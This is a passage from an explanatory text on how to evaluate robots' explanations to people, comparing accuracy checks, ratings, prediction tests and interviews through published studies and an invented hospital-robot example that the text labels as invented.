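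An explanation can also improve what people teach a robot. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people guided a robot arm through carrying a mug across a table. They had to keep the mug upright, low, and away from a laptop and a person. The robot had already learned from demonstrations that neglected one of these requirements. Before asking for more demonstrations, it either gave no guidance, showed what it would currently do, or named the neglected requirement, for example by saying it was uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop.

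Merker and colleagues then had the robot learn from the new demonstrations, and scored the movements it preferred on a scale where the worst and best were 1 point apart. Scores rose by 0.021 after explanations, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot had shown its current behaviour. The differences between explanations and the other two conditions were significant but small.

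Better demonstrations may not account for all of this gain. When the robot had named an aim, the learning software gave more weight to how people handled that aim. It did not do this for the other conditions in the main comparison. The researchers also made sure that the robot always named the right aim, so the result shows that a correct explanation can help people teach, but not that this robot would find one by itself.

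Explanations can take time as well as save it. *Explainable Agents Through Social Cues* (2020), a version of the review by Wallkötter and colleagues described earlier, reports that about half of the papers found that explanations made human-machine teams more efficient, and the other half found no difference. The reviewers suggest that the time people spend taking in an explanation may cancel out the time it saves. At 150 words a minute, the hospital robot's short announcement would take about 3 seconds and the long one about 12. The extra nine seconds are worth it if a porter then moves the bed and saves a six-minute wait, but not if he was already opening the door. Average delivery times would include both the time spent listening and the time saved, which a satisfaction rating might miss.

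Delivery times also have a weakness, because many things besides the announcements affect them. If the hospital hired four more porters in the same week it introduced the long announcement, deliveries might speed up even if nobody listened to the robot. The team could reduce this problem by alternating the two announcements from day to day.

### Checking explanations against a known cause

None of the measures so far requires the explanation to be true. To check whether it is, someone has to know why the robot behaved as it did.

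In January 2026, Love and colleagues arranged this for the explanation software HEXAR. They tested it on a home-assistance robot that could plan tasks, drive between rooms, speak, ask people for help and recommend pizzas. HEXAR has a separate explanation program for each of these five functions. When someone asks a question, a selector chooses which program answers it.

The researchers compared HEXAR with two alternatives. One gave all the robot's logs to a single language model. The other ran all five explanation programs every time and had a language model combine their answers.

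They staged 20 situations in a studio apartment. For example, they put obstacles in the robot's way, left it plugged into its charger, or gave it a faulty plan. They wrote down the true cause for each situation and ran it with three different instructions to the robot, which gave them 60 recordings. Each system answered three questions about each recording, ranging from the general "What happened?" to more specific ones such as "Why did it take you so long?", and so produced 180 explanations.

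Three authors independently marked all 540 explanations without knowing which system had produced each one. They decided whether each explanation contained the true cause and whether it contained anything false, and counted it as accurate only if it met both criteria, with the cause present and nothing false. They had agreed beforehand how to handle doubtful cases, and disagreed on about 1% of decisions.

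| | HEXAR | All five programs combined | One language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained the true cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Contained false information | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Accurate | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Average time to produce | 1.7 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 7.9 seconds |

The two alternatives were about equally accurate overall but made different errors. The single language model often missed the cause, while the combined programs usually found it but added something untrue. When the robot was plugged in, for instance, HEXAR correctly answered that charging had disabled the robot's navigation. The combined programs gave this reason too, but also said that the robot's plan had been wrong. A user who heard that answer might rate it highly for detail, then unplug the robot and waste time rewriting a good plan.

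HEXAR's selector chose the right program 179 times out of 180. In the remaining case, the robot had a faulty plan and someone asked why it had not gone to the living room. The selector sent the question to the navigation program, which replied that it did not have enough information.

The situations had to be staged because the markers needed a correct answer to compare with. If a robot stops unexpectedly during ordinary work, an engineer may take hours to find the cause, or never find it. But staged situations are usually simpler than real ones. Love and colleagues wrote down one main cause for each, and chose situations that matched the five functions for which HEXAR had explanation programs. The results might be less impressive for a fault nobody had anticipated, or one that began in one function and caused trouble in another.

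The 180 explanations are also weaker evidence than 180 independent ones would be, because they cover only 20 situations, with nine explanations each. A system that always misunderstood one situation would lose five percentage points. HEXAR gave only about 13 inaccurate explanations, and two difficult situations could account for most of them. Its lead over the alternatives is too large to come from one or two situations, but its 93% accuracy could easily be several points higher or lower with a different set of 20.

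The hospital team would have a more basic problem with this method, because the closed door, the bed and the penalty for turning back all contributed to the robot's stop. Both announcements would pass if the team recorded the door as the true cause, but only the long one would pass if it recorded the bed. The markers could agree perfectly in either case, because the team would have chosen the cause before they started. A stricter team could list all three causes and count how many each announcement included, but it would still need another way to decide how many a porter needs to hear.

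The main limitation of the 93% figure is that it does not measure whether HEXAR helps anyone. No users took part, and Love and colleagues leave user studies for later. One of their staged causes was a high variance in the robot's estimate of where a person was standing. An explanation that gave this cause would count as accurate even if the user did not understand it. This kind of check is best for ruling out false explanations before users hear them and for retesting after every software update.

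### Whether the measures agree

The evidence suggests that ratings agree closely with other ratings, but not reliably with what people can do. An evaluator therefore probably can't save work by using ratings alone.

In the guide-dog study, satisfaction with the explanations and trust in the robot had a correlation of 0.949, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers conclude that better explanations are critical for increasing trust. But the same people gave both ratings after the same walk, and some of the trust statements were also about how well the robot communicated. Some participants had minor collisions with walls or beams the robot did not detect, which could have lowered both ratings. A correlation this high suggests that the two questionnaires measured much the same thing, perhaps how well the walk went.

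Silva and colleagues found that scores on their questionnaire had a correlation of 0.56 with trust, but only 0.15 with the number of questions people answered correctly. The weaker correlation was statistically significant, but a person's score would be almost useless for predicting how many answers they got right. This may be partly because the software gave wrong advice on 5 of the 14 main questions, with explanations that supported the wrong answers. Someone convinced by every explanation would have rated them highly and got those five questions wrong.

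These figures compare people with one another, but the hospital team wants to compare announcements. Ratings could in principle rank two announcements correctly even if each porter's rating revealed little about that porter. Silva and colleagues' results give little support for this either. Some types of explanation got significantly higher questionnaire scores than others, but no type led to significantly more correct answers.

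Hase and Bansal tested whether students' ratings of explanations were linked to how well the students predicted the software's decisions. The students rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the software had made its decision. For film reviews, the researchers estimated that raising a rating from 4 to 5 went with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. The range for the income data was almost the same. Both ranges include zero but also a modest benefit, and the researchers say they have not shown that there is no link.

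A rating could mislead a designer. On the income data, LIME had an average rating of 5.36 and improved predictions by about 11 points. A combination of four methods had a similar average rating, 5.10, but improved predictions by only 0.3 points. Both improvements are uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so the true difference may be smaller.

Newer studies of robots are similarly mixed. In HiBRIDGE, people preferred the stepwise explanations but predicted the robot's behavior no better with them. In *Mirror Eyes*, self-rated awareness and stop times both improved. The robot's reflections showed people which object or plate it was attending to, which was the information they needed for the task. This may be why the measures agreed. A stepwise account of whom a robot chose to address is much less directly useful for guessing its next remark.

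Computed scores such as Rosenfeld's would be the easiest replacement, but they may not agree with tests of people either. Biessmann and Refiano (2021) examined this in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, using three methods that mark which parts of a photograph mattered most to software that recognises emotions. They hid everything except the most important 5% to 60% of each picture and asked 62 people whether the face was happy or angry. For the computed score, they measured how well the software did on the same partly hidden pictures.

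People consistently did best with guided backpropagation and worst with the simplest of the three methods. No method was clearly best on the computed score, and sometimes the method that had helped people least scored highest. Biessmann and Refiano describe the two kinds of measure as "not correlated" in their paper's full title, but they compared rankings and did not report a correlation. A correlation would mean little with only three methods.

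Their result does not show that the computed score was wrong. People can recognise a smile from the outline of a mouth, so a method that picks out outlines will help them even if the software relied on something else. The software's own performance may be better evidence of what the software used, which an engineer looking for a fault in the hospital robot would want to know. A porter would benefit more from knowing what people can use, and people's performance is better evidence of that.

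## Combining both kinds of evidence in one evaluation

The table roughly compares the methods the hospital team could use. A badly chosen test can still do worse than a good interview, and a bad interview can do worse than a good test.

| Method | Finding unforeseen problems | Comparing systems | Generalising | Cost | Repeatability | Checking truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualitative assessment | Good | Poor | Weak on how common a view is | High per person | Low to moderate | Only if developers test the robot |
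| Ratings | Poor | Good for preferences | Good with enough of the right people | Low | Good | No |
| Prediction tests | Poor | Good | Only to situations like those tested | Moderate | Good | No |
| Task performance | Fair | Good | Good if the setting is realistic | High | Moderate | No |
| Accuracy checks | Poor | Good | Only to causes like those staged | High at first, then lower | Good | Yes, if someone knows the cause |
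| Computed scores | Poor | Good, but may not reflect users' needs | To many explanations, not to people | Low | Very good | Partly, for some scores |

Veling and McGinn recommend qualitative studies for explaining statistical results, though they accept that such studies lack the precision of experiments. Wachowiak and colleagues advise evaluators to use several methods and compare the outcomes, because different methods can lead to different conclusions.

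### Three orders of work

An evaluator can interview people first to decide what to measure, measure first and use interviews to explain the results, or do both at once. *Achieving Integration in Mixed Methods Designs* (Fetters, Curry and Creswell, 2013), a guide for health researchers, calls these designs exploratory sequential, explanatory sequential and convergent.

Interviewing first suits a team that does not yet know what could go wrong. Fetters and colleagues describe a study of why some American hospitals have lower death rates among heart-attack patients. The researchers interviewed 158 staff at 11 hospitals with very high or very low death rates, then used the staff's ideas to write a questionnaire for a survey of 537 hospitals. Staff at the better hospitals had described mistakes as opportunities to learn. In the survey, hospitals that encouraged clinicians to solve problems creatively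 had death rates 0.84 percentage points lower. The interviews could not have produced this figure, and a questionnaire written without them might not have asked about creativity. This order is slow, however, and the questionnaire may miss whatever the interviewees did not mention.

Measuring first makes sense when a team has a clear question but may get a puzzling answer. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants had to identify what had caused a software agent's problem. When the cause was that an essential object had moved, 86% of those who got an explanation were right, compared with 33% of those who did not. When the cause was that a non-essential object had been removed, the figures were 27% and 3%. The explanations helped in both cases, and people who got them were more satisfied. But the percentages do not show why nearly three-quarters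 of the people who got an explanation still missed the second cause. Interviews with some of them could show whether they had misread the explanation, doubted it or struggled with the answer form.

If the test comes first, a team can also use its results to choose whom to interview. The most useful people to interview may be those who were confident in their wrong answers.

Collecting both kinds of evidence at once lets a team compare each person's comments with the same person's scores. The guide-dog study described earlier, *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, invited a comment along with the ratings after each walk. On the Spanish ward, Gebellí and Ros combined questionnaires about usability, use and understanding with open questions. In *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots*, they describe five types of user. Two types used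 the robot a lot, but one was enthusiastic and the other disillusioned. Grouping users by usage alone would have put these two types together. However, a team that collects both kinds of evidence at once may hear about a new problem too late to add it to the test.

Studies that combine quantitative and qualitative methods often have only a small qualitative part. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies, of which 65 used only quantitative methods, 20 only qualitative ones and 36 both. In 17 of those 36, researchers added some qualitative feedback to an experiment. Eleven of the 17 used open survey questions, and only one used interviews.

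### A robot outside a bed shop

In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) measured first and interviewed afterwards. They studied a robot's deployment in a shop, not its explanations, but their results show what interviews can add to counts.

The researchers filmed the entrance of a bedding shop in Japan for 12 days. There was no robot on four of those days. On another four, a 28-centimetre-tall humanoid robot chatted with passers-by, and on the remaining four, the same robot stood on a specially made display stand.

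| | No robot | Robot | Robot on stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passers-by who stopped | 0.73% | 1.50% | 2.48% |
| Of those who stopped: staff approached them | 19.7% | 13.4% | 4.8% |
| Of those who stopped: went into the shop | 32.0% | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| Of those who stopped: bought something | 11.6% | 5.5% | 2.6% |
| Number of purchases | 17 | 18 | 13 |

With the stand, the robot more than tripled the share of people who stopped, but it did not increase sales. The following week, the researchers interviewed the manager and five sales staff to find out why. The staff said the robot mainly attracted children, and one said that "children don't buy beds". They had also held back because they did not want to interrupt a conversation. The robot sometimes paused before replying, so they could not tell when it had finished.

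The videos support the point about children. Groups of children without an adult made up 3% of the groups that stopped when there was no robot, and 40% when the robot was on its stand.

The evidence that staff held back is weaker. Song and colleagues point out that staff can approach a smaller percentage of those who stop without approaching fewer people. Converting the percentages back into numbers shows that staff approached about 29 groups without the robot, 44 with the robot alone and 24 with the stand. Reluctance may explain the lower number on the days with the stand, but staff approached more groups than usual on the days with the robot alone. They may also have been busy or seen little point in approaching children, and six interviews are not enough to separate these reasons.

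Even so, the interviews changed what a designer would do next. A designer who saw only the first row of the table would keep the stand and perhaps build a bigger one. Song and colleagues instead recommend agreeing on a signal for staff to take over, such as having the robot announce that a clerk will help.

### A full evaluation of the hospital robot

This evaluation is invented, including all its numbers and quotations. The hospital team has to choose between two announcements for when the robot waits at the closed door:

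| Version | Announcement |
|---|---|
| A | "I have stopped because the door is closed. I will wait here until it is safe to go on." |
| B | "The door is closed and a bed is blocking the side corridor. Please open the door or move the bed." |

Four developers first check the stated causes by rerunning the planning software in simulation. The robot drives through when the door is open and takes the side corridor when the bed is gone. Both versions therefore give real causes, though version A leaves out the bed. One developer objects that the software checks only whether the scanner shows a clear path, not whether it is "safe" to go on. The other three think everyone will understand "safe" to mean a clear path, and the team keeps the word.

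The team then interviews 12 nurses, six about each version. Most of those who hear A like it. "It's careful," one says. "It knows if there's somebody behind the door." Three others say much the same, but the scanner cannot detect anyone behind a closed door. Three of the nurses who hear B dislike its tone. "I've got patients," one says. "I'm not its assistant." But only one of the six who hear B believes the robot can tell if someone is behind the door.

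Four nurses out of six are too few to show how common the false belief is, but they are a good reason to test for it. The team recruits 80 nurses from other wards who have never met the robot and randomly assigns 40 to each version. Each nurse watches a recording of the robot stopping, rates the announcement from 1 to 7, and answers this question:

> The robot is driving along a corridor. A nurse is about to come out of a room, but the door is still closed. What will the robot do before the door opens?

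The right answer is that the robot will carry on at the same speed. The nurses also write down the reason for their prediction. Before collecting any answers, the team records that predictions will count for more than ratings, because a nurse who expects the robot to slow down might step in front of it. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend registering such plans in advance, which also makes it harder for the team to favour the result it prefers.

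Fetters and colleagues suggest presenting numbers and comments side by side, in what they call a joint display:

| | Version A | Version B | What the interviews add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 5.8 | 5.1 | A sounded caring, B like an order |
| Correct predictions | 22 of 40 (55%) | 31 of 40 (77.5%) | A's wording suggested an ability the robot lacks |
| Wrong because they thought the robot would sense the nurse | 14 | 3 | "Safe" implied that the robot knew who was there |
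| Wrong for other reasons | 4 | 6 | No clear pattern |

Nurses preferred A but predicted the robot better after hearing B. The difference in correct predictions is 77.5 − 55 = 22.5 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary between samples of this size, is

√(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 40 + 0.775 × 0.225 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.103, or 10.3 points.

The 95% interval is 22.5 ± 1.96 × 10.3, or about 2 to 43 points. B is probably better on this question, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. The team would need about 160 nurses in each group to narrow the interval to ±10 points.

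The written reasons link the interviews to the test. Without the nurses who thought the robot would sense someone (14 for A and 3 for B), A would have slightly fewer wrong answers than B, so this false belief accounts for B's whole lead. The interviews suggest that the phrase "until it is safe" reassured nurses, which raised A's rating, but also made them think the robot could sense people behind doors.

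The developers' check could not have revealed this, because A's stated cause was true. Three developers had discussed the misleading word and approved it. If the team had relied only on the developers and the ratings, it would have chosen A.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found a similar gap between satisfaction and understanding. Participants learned about Social Security, which was unfamiliar to them, from software that explained its advice. They reported satisfaction even with placebic explanations, and their satisfaction was only weakly related to their test results. The tests were better than satisfaction ratings at identifying explanations that people could act on.

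The hospital result has two weaknesses. First, the team chose the prediction question because the interviews had revealed a fault in A, so the 22.5 points measure one false belief rather than understanding in general. A question about whether the robot always needs help at a closed door might have favoured A. Second, some nurses may think that robots can sense people behind doors regardless of the announcement. A third group that heard no announcement would show how many.

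The team rejects A, softens B and adds the missing fact to it: "The door is closed and a bed is blocking the side corridor. I can't tell if anyone is behind the door. Could someone please open it or move the bed?" The team should then test this version with different nurses. It should also consider making the robot slow down beside closed doors, which would protect people who have never heard an announcement.

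### When the results conflict

A team should check whether its results contradict each other before deciding which to believe. The nurses' ratings and predictions did not contradict each other, because people can like a sentence that misleads them.

*Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research* (Moffatt, White and colleagues, 2006) describes a randomised trial in which questionnaires and interviews gave conflicting results. The trial tested welfare advice with 126 people aged over 60 in Newcastle. Standard questionnaires about health and social life showed little effect. But in interviews with 25 of the participants, those who had received extra money described wide-ranging benefits, such as being able to afford transport and better food, and worrying less.

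The researchers worked through six steps. They checked whether the two methods addressed different questions, whether each was sound, whether the interviewees resembled the other participants, and whether more data would help. They also checked whether the advice had worked as planned and whether the questionnaires covered the benefits people described.

Several of these steps helped. When the researchers first measured the effects, some people had not yet received their money, and others had received it only about two months earlier. The questionnaires also did not cover some of the benefits, such as staying independent. The findings on physical health did not conflict, because the questionnaires showed no improvement and the interviewees had not expected any.

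A team could misuse such checks to rescue a result it hoped for. Moffatt and colleagues found that their interviews were more positive than their measurements. *The clinical and cost effectiveness of a Breathlessness Intervention Service*, a trial of support for patients who struggle to breathe, found the same and later used the same six steps. The hospital team should be just as thorough when the measurements are positive and the interviews are negative.

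If the conflict remains, the purpose of the explanation should decide which evidence counts most.

For safety, the worst credible result should count most. If even one nurse says she would step in front of the robot because it "knows" she is there, the team should hold back the announcement until they have investigated. Neither a high average rating nor a good average score on a prediction test should ever outweigh her answer, since the few people who predicted wrongly may be the ones who get hurt. If the interviews raise no concerns but the test reveals dangerous mistakes, the team should rely on the test results.

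When explanations are used for debugging, accuracy checks and successful repairs should outweigh engineers' stated preferences. If engineers prefer a short message but find the fault more often with a long one, the team should keep the long one and ask them what makes it tiresome. If an explanation is accurate but engineers still cannot find the fault, their comments are the best guide to what is missing.

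When a team evaluates acceptance, much of what it wants to know is people's opinions, so ratings and interviews deserve more weight. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, had 18 older adults use speech to adjust how a robot moved while it helped them with physical tasks such as scratching. When the robot answered them, they rated it as more interactive and transparent. The person a robot is touching is the best judge of whether its replies are reassuring. If ratings and comments disagree, the team should check whether people keep using the robot, because it is easy to give a good rating out of politeness. The team should not count acceptance as a success if it depends on a false belief, as with version A.

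Many explanations have to serve more than one purpose. For these, the team should discard any that fail the accuracy check, then any that lead to dangerous predictions, and finally use ratings and comments to choose among the rest.

### When interviews are enough

Combining methods takes time and is not always worthwhile. Seibt, Vestergaard and Damholdt, in *The Complexity of Human Social Interactions Calls for Mixed Methods in HRI*, argue that human social life is too complex for quantitative methods alone. But Krumsvik and Johansen (2026), in *Beyond integration*, point out that using several methods is not inherently better than using one rigorously. They cite a review of 57 mixed-methods studies in educational psychology, 35% of which gave no identifiable reason for combining methods.

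A purely qualitative study is enough when the team only needs to know that a problem exists. If one nurse did not know her medicines were outside the door, that is reason enough to add a message to the ward's phone. Interviews are also enough to draw up a first list of events the robot should explain. If a hospital has only 12 porters and the team talks to all of them, the team does not need statistics to estimate what the porters think, though it would still have to test what they understand.

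Interviews alone cannot show that one announcement works better than another, that it saves time, or that most people understand it. They also cannot establish that an explanation is faithful.

They are also weak evidence that a problem is absent. If none of 12 randomly chosen nurses had thought the robot could sense people behind doors, the team could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 22% of all nurses believed it (by the earlier formula for missed problems, 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). That limit is far too high for a robot that drives past closed doors all day.
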